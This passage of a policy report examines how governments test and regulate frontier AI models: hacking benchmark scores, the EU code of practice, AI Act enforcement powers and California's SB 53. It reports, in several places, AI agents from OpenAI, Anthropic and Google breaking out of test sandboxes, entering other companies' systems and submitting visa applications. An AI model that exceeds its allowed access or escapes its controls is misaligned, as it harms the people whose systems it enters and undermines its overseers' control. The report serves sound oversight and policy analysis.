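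Limits on usage can also make thorough testing impractical unless the developer is willing to raise them. One attempt at "The Last Ones" can use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If a company allowed a customer 100,000 tokens a minute, such an attempt would take almost 17 hours, and ten in a row would take about a week.

Safeguards are a greater obstacle. As with GPT-6 Astra, an ordinary customer's test of hacking skill would mostly measure the filters.

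A developer can also change or withdraw a closed model, so a tester may not be able to repeat an earlier result. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for every customer after the US export order, and an ordinary contract would not have preserved a British tester's access.

### One hacking test on three models

ExploitBench shows how much an institute can do with each kind of model. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it. The model tries to build the most powerful attack it can and earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code it chooses. Its score is the percentage of available points it earns.

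CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect and allowed each model up to 300 messages per task. The table also includes CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Open-weight | Closed, on public sale | Closed, announced without a public release |
| Where it ran | The institute's rented servers | A remote service | A remote service |
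| Filters around the model | None added | Switched off | Switched off |
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 48.4% | 65.6% |
| What the institute could have done without consent | The same test | A test with the filters on | Nothing |

The institute needed no help to produce the GLM-5.2 column. It downloaded the weights and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly. It had the means to go further by removing the model's training to refuse, but left that training in place.

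For these scores, CAISI tested a version of Opus 4.8 that was not on sale, with the public version's filters turned off. If the institute had used an ordinary account, the filters might have ended some attacks early. A score of 20%, say, could then have meant either a weak model or a strong one behind good filters. That would have made the comparison with GLM-5.2 unreliable, so even a report on a Chinese open-weight model depended on the cooperation of American developers.

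Mythos Preview had the highest ExploitBench score by a wide margin. GPT-5.5, which was on public sale, scored only 40.7% on ExploitBench but 70.5% on CTF-Archive, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview. An institute that had tested only products on sale could reasonably have concluded from CTF-Archive that it had seen the best hacking model available. It would have needed Anthropic's permission to test Mythos Preview and discover that the model was far better at building working attacks on a browser.

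## What does the EU code of practice bind companies to?

A developer that puts a frontier model on the EU market must by law evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, whether or not a government body tests it. The EU's code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers that don't sign it still have to meet the duties.

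### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They apply to a model's "provider", the company that places it on the EU market, which for a frontier model is normally its developer. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce text or speech or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech is not covered, however much computing power its training used.

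Every provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to the companies that build products on its model, adopt a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of open-weight models with a suitable licence can be exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models, such as threats to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

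The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, which it might want to do for some distilled models. Under its counting rules, a developer that distils a new model from a larger one doesn't count the operations used to train the larger model, so the new model could be fairly capable and still stay under the threshold. The developer does have to count the operations it used to generate private synthetic training data, even data it later threw away.

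CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, lists four additional duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which prompted the British parliamentarians' complaint.

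The code details the Act's obligations in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risks. The European Commission says in a Q&A updated in July 2026 that the code "does not impose obligations" beyond those in the Act. A company can withdraw its signature at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

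The European Commission could find a company in breach of the Act even if it signed the code and followed it closely. The Commission reserves the presumption of conformity for companies that follow harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that will eventually replace the code. Under this presumption, regulators assume that a company complies with the law. CSET writes that companies following the code also enjoy the presumption, which contradicts the Commission's position.

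### The risk framework

The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains ten commitments. First, a signatory writes a framework that explains how it will assess its models, how much risk it will accept and which safeguards it will add as the models improve. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

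The framework has to cover at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It might set one tier at taking over a small, undefended network and the next at breaking into a well-defended one. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do now, and the company has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached.

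The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its tests understate the model's abilities or its safeguards fail. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it has promised not to proceed until it has dealt with them, and it may have to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

That is a firm promise, but each company sets its own limit, so two signatories could accept quite different levels of risk from hacking and both keep their word. The code does restrain them somewhat. They must justify their limits to the AI Office, and their frameworks must be "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. A company with much looser limits than its rivals would struggle to meet that standard. But the AI Office has no common limit to check the companies' choices against.

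Much of the chapter also depends on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Officials can use this definition to argue that a company has done too little, but it does not specify how much access or testing would be enough.

### The model report

Before release, the company carries out a full assessment and writes a model report for the AI Office. According to Samwald and colleagues, the company explains in the report why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that judgement. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and a description of the access outside evaluators had. The company also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. This is far more than companies promised the White House in 2023.

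A signatory must supply the report by the time the model goes on the market, which is too late for officials to use it in deciding on a release. Unlike a drug company, the developer does not have to wait for approval. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before officials see the full test results.

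A company may redact its report only where national security law requires redaction. That exception could matter for American developers, since their agreements with the US institute now support testing in classified environments. National security law might bar a company from sending the EU some of the most useful findings about a model's hacking abilities.

Signatories must generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, and sooner if a serious incident or a new capability undermines the original reasoning. They have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

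### Outside evaluation and its exceptions

Signatories also promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model before its release, in addition to their own staff. Samwald and colleagues define independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Evaluators should get adequate time, information and computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's internals and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 business days only as an example of adequate time, so a company that allowed less could argue that its tests needed less.

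There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For example, a company that has put its flagship model through the full process can sell a smaller version without outside evaluation if it foresees no materially different way for the smaller model to cause harm, the smaller model scores no higher on current lightweight benchmarks, and nothing else about it suggests a greater risk. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so it might need outside testers for hacking but not for manipulation. Its next flagship would probably score higher than the last and so not qualify.

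A company can also compare its model with one that was on the market before the code appeared, even if the earlier model never went through the full process, unless there are reasonable grounds to think the earlier model's risks are unacceptable. The company runs the benchmarks and makes the judgement itself, but it must justify the result in its report.

The second exception applies if the company looks for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint qualified ones. It may then go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Qualified evaluators are in short supply, and the European Commission has said it will take into account that outside evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent.

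The company chooses the evaluators and must explain its choice. It can pick a private firm, so the code gives UK AISI and other institutes no right to test a model. But a signatory with a new flagship model cannot simply refuse all outside evaluators, as it could under the voluntary arrangements in Britain and America.

Signatories also promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their models after release, including to a version with minimal safeguards. They may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow the rules, which would help with the problem of companies closing testers' accounts for sending malicious prompts. They also normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators still have to apply for access, and each company writes its own selection criteria.

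### Serious incidents

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The code adds deadlines, which run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
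| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply if the company has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model caused the incident. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

OpenAI worked out on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. If the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the code's deadline for a first report was 25 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack nine days before that. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI for a late report before 2 August, when its power to impose fines began.

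The code is less thorough on incidents that cause no serious harm. An Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications during testing, but this would probably not qualify as a serious incident because the State Department processed none of them. Samwald and colleagues define a "near miss" as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Companies have to consider near misses when they reassess their models, but the code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss by itself.

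### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission does not explain the difference between the two counts. The page did not list Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

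Several of the companies that signed had reservations. OpenAI saw the code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, but Mistral had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act, which the Commission refused. Google said it would sign but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

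xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes its complaint that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions went too far. The company therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on 18 July 2025 (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). He said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). He also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus and Siemens, had asked the Commission to "Stop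 the Clock", according to the financial news site TipRanks.

Kaplan's quoted remarks do not identify the measures he meant, but he may be right about some of them. For example, the code asks companies to give outside evaluators free access after release, while the four duties that CSET lists do not mention outside evaluators. The Commission answers that the code only offers guidance on existing duties, and that a company that dislikes its methods can use others. That answer is weaker if officials judge companies that use other methods against the code.

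### Did developers weaken the code?

The companies helped shape a document that the Commission would later use to judge their compliance, which gave them a motive and an opportunity to weaken it. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, according to the European Commission. They received more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. The law firm Paul, Weiss counts three drafts before the final version, which was published about two months late.

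Some changes suggest that the text became softer. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final code has ten. The experts also left out key performance indicators, which officials could have used to check companies' progress, and told readers not to expect any in the final version. The final code lists not retaliating against employees who report dangers as only one of seven examples of a healthy risk culture, although EU whistleblower law applies separately.

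The number of commitments is poor evidence because drafters can merge commitments without dropping their content. The experts also said they had replaced the indicators with sharper reporting commitments. Fixed numerical limits might have become outdated, because models' hacking skills improved quickly over the following year.

Companies valued their access to the AI Office, which sponsored the drafting. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the office's "direct engagement" with industry in remarks to Reuters reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But civil society groups, academics, copyright holders and governments also took part, and the drafts do not show who asked for which change. The safety chapter's lead writers described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, in a statement published by the Future of Life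 Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks.

The main evidence that participation made the code workable is that most of the leading American developers accepted the safety chapter, including xAI, which disliked much of the rest. Without them, the AI Office would have had to examine a different compliance method for each company. Complaints from Google and xAI are weak evidence of the code's strength, since companies often complain about regulation, but Meta gave up the benefits of signing, so it probably thought the commitments had some force. The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the criticism. The final code leaves companies a lot of discretion, especially over how much risk to accept, but it is not clear that their lobbying caused this.

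### What refusing to sign costs a company

A company can legally refuse to sign the code and continue to sell its models in the EU. It still has to comply with the Act and report to the AI Office on how it does so. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. Even Meta, which refused to sign, may therefore have to go through the code line by line. The law firm William Fry calls proving that a company's measures are equivalent to the code's "a far from simple task".

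The Commission says that companies outside the code may also receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing. A developer that stays out to protect its secrets might therefore have to reveal more of them. The Commission still oversees companies that stay out. In late August 2026, it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

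If the Commission fines a company for breaching the Act, it may give the company credit for commitments carried out under the code. The AI Office also promised that for the first year, until 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

A company as large as Meta can probably manage the extra paperwork, and the greater burden is having to defend its own methods to a regulator that already has preferred ones. Refusing to sign the code or leaving it scores 1 for exit on the 0 to 3 scale, because the company loses goodwill and favourable treatment but keeps its market. The consequences could become more serious if the Commission formally approves the code and gives it "general validity" throughout the EU, as the Act allows. The Commission might then expect companies to follow the code whether or not they had signed.

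## What can the EU AI Office compel?

A developer that refuses to sign the code of practice is still subject to the AI Office's oversight under the AI Act. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, which the AI Office is part of, gained the power to demand documents and access to models, order companies to reduce risks or withdraw models, and impose fines. Neither UK AISI nor the US institute can do any of these things. The Commission sent its first formal demands for information later that month. As far as public reports show, it had not used the other powers by early December.

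### The four articles

The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* give the wording as of 27 July 2026, after the amending law called the Omnibus.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Officials need them to judge whether the company complies |
| 92 | Demand access to a model and evaluate it | The information was insufficient, or officials are investigating a systemic risk |
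| 93 | Demand compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company acted intentionally or negligently |

The Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but the official text marks no changes to these four articles. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the August 2027 deadline for older models still stands. That later deadline matters little for frontier models, because the leading developers have since released newer ones.

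A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, list what officials want, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Officials can ask for the documentation the Act already requires and anything else they need to assess compliance. A company could object that a question goes beyond that purpose, but it can't lawfully ignore a valid request. Its lawyers may answer for it, though the company remains responsible for any errors.

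Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model in two cases. It can check whether a company complies with the Act if the company's answers to the office's questions were inadequate. It can also investigate a model's systemic risks without asking those questions first, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the board's approval.

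The Act mentions access through an ordinary software interface and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, also lets officials ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. They can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must not impose limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and officials can make it switch off logs that would show what they are testing.

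Formally, this is full white-box access, but the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. A company could reasonably object to handing over its weights for a test that only requires asking the model questions.

Article 93 has the most serious consequences and fairly loose conditions. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not repeat that condition. On the wording alone, officials could demand a recall without testing the model, although a court would probably want strong evidence that such a drastic step was necessary. A company can also offer commitments to reduce a risk, which the Commission can then make binding, in an arrangement similar to a CFIUS agreement.

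Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Using the previous year's turnover favours companies that are growing quickly. If a developer's turnover rose from €10 billion to €30 billion in a year, its maximum fine would be €300 million, or 1% of its current turnover.

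### What happens if a company refuses

The Commission would normally start with technical compliance dialogues with the company, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". The document says the Commission may use its formal powers when those dialogues are not sufficient. If a developer still would not open its model to testers, the Commission would adopt a decision specifying the kind of access it wanted, the conditions and the deadline.

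The law does not set the length of that deadline. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the company can ask for more time before the deadline passes if it gives good reasons. Officials then consider whether a delay would harm the investigation. The company can also object to the outside experts the Commission has appointed, for example because they have ties to a rival.

If the company missed the deadline, the Commission could open proceedings and send it preliminary findings. The company would have at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. It could see the documents the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Under confidentiality terms, its outside lawyers and technical experts could normally see the rest of the file, except for the Commission's internal papers.

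The Commission would then close the case or impose a fine. It has five years to do so. If a refusal continues, the five years begin only when it ends. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* records that a company can challenge any of the Commission's decisions under the Act before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Appealing a fine carries some risk, because the court can increase it as well as reduce or cancel it.

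None of this guarantees testers access to the model, because a company could pay the fine and keep refusing. Article 101 refers in passing to "periodic penalty payments", which regulators usually charge for each day or week that a company fails to comply, but its list of powers provides only for ordinary fines. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission could charge a company more the longer it refuses. The procedure might also take longer than the model's commercial life. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about three months after GPT-6 Astra.

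The implementing regulation lets officials order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before they open proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. A developer might challenge the legal basis for this power. The Act asked the Commission to write detailed arrangements and safeguards for evaluations and fines, and none of the four articles mentions interim measures.

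### The information requests of August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the break-ins by their models before telling the public. At the end of July, officials were still deciding whether to follow up formally, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office's first formal requests for information followed within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date may be more reliable because his firm represents model providers in the EU and dealt with the AI Office on their behalf.

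Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received requests about safety, and about 20 others received requests about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The safety requests covered how companies secure their models, how outsiders evaluate them and how companies monitor their use. They included a question about whether companies run models in environments that the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). Officials also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work, which may make the code's vague standard of "appropriate" testing more concrete.

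Virkkunen said on 9 October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin.

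The AI Office headed the documents "Simple request for information", which could wrongly suggest that answering is optional. According to Mondaq, a company can lawfully leave a "simple" request unanswered if it concerns an AI system under the AI Office's supervision, such as a chatbot. For the underlying models, however, Article 91 requires an answer and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to give one.

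Some companies have replied, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave no details. The Commission claims that the rules have already forced developers to hand over information (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*), but it has not published the answers or said whether anyone missed a deadline. No evaluation under Article 92, corrective measure under Article 93 or fine under Article 101 had become public by early December.

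The EU therefore scores 2 for information on the 0 to 3 scale. Companies have a legal duty to answer, and the Commission has invoked it, but no public account describes a company refusing and then complying. The copyright requests may have come closest, because according to Mondaq they went to companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues.

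Sanctions also score 2, because the law provides for fines but the Commission has not yet imposed any. In July, groups including the non-profit SaferAI urged the Commission to use its new powers early. SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, argued that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

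Some European lawmakers and officials doubt that the Commission wants a fight with American companies. When it announced fines of €890 million against Google that month under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American firms and threatened retaliation. By mid-September, Google had changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its own services, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Both the fines and Google's response are reasons to take the threat of an AI fine seriously, although a competition case is easier to prove than one about a risk that has not yet caused harm.

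### Who would run the tests?

The AI Office had about 125 staff in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express. In July the Commission had announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies (WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026)). The office's work includes copyright, some chatbots, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, says the office has far too few staff for the risks it has to handle. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also thinks it needs far more people and expertise.

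Staff numbers are a poor guide to how many people could run a difficult hacking test. UK AISI needed five months and outside help to build its hardest simulated network. According to etailment, the Commission was still working in mid-September on its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. Virkkunen has acknowledged that these models are becoming harder to evaluate and that the work takes expertise and time.

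The European Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser on model testing and invited bids for technical assistance that includes evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or choose other experts through a public call.

The independence rules for these experts could shrink an already small pool of candidates. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, staff or resources. Many of the people who know frontier models best gained that knowledge by testing them for developers. The regulation does not exclude such people automatically, so officials will have to weigh their experience against their ties to developers.

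Officials also need to know what to ask. They now have a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. These channels could reveal incidents that a developer has noticed but not reported. The Commission can inspect premises and interview staff when it investigates an AI system that a company has built on its own model, but Articles 91 to 93 do not include a similar right to inspect premises when it investigates only the model.

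### Does the Act reach a model before release?

Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on models before they reach the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the 2026 incidents, because they happened while developers were testing their models. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, said the exemption left Europeans "unprotected".

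The Commission disagrees. Regnier said the law applies from the testing phase if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, another official said more cautiously that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

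The wording of the exemption favours the developers, since it contains no exception for tests that go wrong. But the Commission can reasonably argue that breaking into another company's computers is no longer just testing. The exemption is also weaker if the model being tested was already available in the EU. A company that sells any frontier model in the EU has to protect that model and its infrastructure, so officials can ask about its security without relying on the incident.

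The dispute now affects several developers. Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If a court rejected the Commission's interpretation, the Commission could still question these developers about their products on sale in the EU, but it could not punish them under the Act for what an unreleased model had done.

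Even by its own interpretation, the Commission has no right to test a model simply because a company is about to launch it. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it learns of these models before launch. UK AISI, by contrast, has no legal rights but often gets access earlier.

### Keeping a model out of Europe

A developer can avoid the duties attached to a new model by not offering it in the EU. GovAI found that companies already delay or withhold some releases there, though perhaps for other reasons, such as privacy law or a shortage of computing power.

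A developer can withhold one model from the EU and keep selling its others there. It would then lose only the extra sales the new model would have brought, whereas leaving the EU altogether would lose it all its European customers. Delaying the model by a few months would lose it even less. Withholding is most attractive for a model the developer doesn't plan to sell widely, such as one with unusual hacking abilities that it offers to a few trusted organisations. Someone outside Europe could still use such a model to attack European networks, but the Commission would have no clear right to examine it.

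Exit scores 2 because the Commission could bar a company's model from the EU market under Article 93 but has not yet done so. This threat is strongest against a developer already selling a successful model in Europe, which would lose existing customers as well as potential ones.

### Access to Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, UK AISI received the model for testing, but the AI Office reportedly did not. The Commission could not have forced Anthropic to provide access, because its powers did not begin until August.

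The Commission's position became more difficult on 12 June, when the US export order cut off foreign access to the newer Claude Mythos 5. The controls lasted until 30 June. On 6 October, AFP reported in an article carried by The New Indian Express that it had taken the EU months to test Mythos following the American orders.

AFP does not specify which Mythos model the EU tested, when it did so or what access Anthropic provided. If the months are counted from the order of 12 June, the Commission's new powers were probably in force by the time of the test, but AFP does not report that officials used them. In September the Commission said it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about testing their models, but declined to discuss particular versions or whether they were available in the EU. Access scores 2 because the law entitles the Commission to examine a model on the EU market,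 but no published account shows it doing so against a developer's wishes.

An EU official told AFP anonymously that the problem could arise again. If the White House asked developers to keep new models from the EU, as it did with UK AISI in September, a developer could tell the Commission that it was only following its government's wishes. That would not be a legal excuse under the AI Act for a model already on sale in Europe, and the threat of a fine might persuade the company to ignore an informal request.

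A formal export order would be much harder to overcome. Violating one can bring criminal penalties, whereas the Commission can only impose fines and restrict a company's business in Europe. A developer facing conflicting demands would almost certainly obey the American order and argue in court that it had no lawful way to give the Commission access. Banning the model from the EU would not help the testers, because the American order would already have cut off European customers. The Commission would probably have to negotiate with Washington, as the British government did.

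## What do US state laws force developers to disclose?

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so most disclosure requirements for American developers come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as do parts of a similar law in Illinois. These laws require developers to publish their safety plans and report some accidents, but they do not give any government body the right to test a model.

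### Who SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, but SB 53 requires neither.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold. Later training counts towards the total, so a developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it would be covered.

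Most of the duties apply only to large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up below that threshold that trained a very capable model with investors' money would only have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents, and follow the rules on whistleblowers and misleading statements. It would not be subject to the law's civil penalties.

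SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

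### What developers must publish and report

| Item | Who must provide it | Who receives it | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Anyone, on the company's website | Reviewed every year; major changes published within 30 days | The framework, with any redactions |
| Transparency report | All covered developers, with more detail from large ones | Anyone, on the company's website | By the model's release | The report, with any redactions |
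| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Nothing |
| Critical safety incident | All covered developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Anonymised annual totals, from 2027 |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All covered developers | The police or another suitable authority | 24 hours after discovery | The law does not say |

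Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does if so, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks.

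The state can, however, fine a company for breaking its published framework, which it could not do under the voluntary commitments of 2023. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. That may be an important loophole, because developers have weakened their commitments before. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at certain danger points.

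A large developer's transparency report summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Companies may include this summary in the safety reports they already publish with new models. Californians therefore see some material that goes mainly to regulators under the EU's code of practice, but California's officials get much less detail than the EU's AI Office does.

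The summaries of internal use cover the dangers of models the company itself uses, including unreleased ones. These summaries are confidential, and the law does not specify how detailed they must be.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 doesn't give officials an automatic right to read that version, although the state attorney general might be able to subpoena it.

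### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague responsible for such matters about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees who report breaches have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

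Large developers must also provide an internal channel for employees to report such concerns anonymously. They must send the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports with their directors every quarter. These requirements could help expose problems that managers would rather not report and that the state has few other ways to learn about.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.2% of a year's sales. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for the same company would be at least 15 times as much. Even if fined for several violations, a leading developer would probably worry more about the publicity and the lawsuit than about the money.

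### New York's RAISE Act

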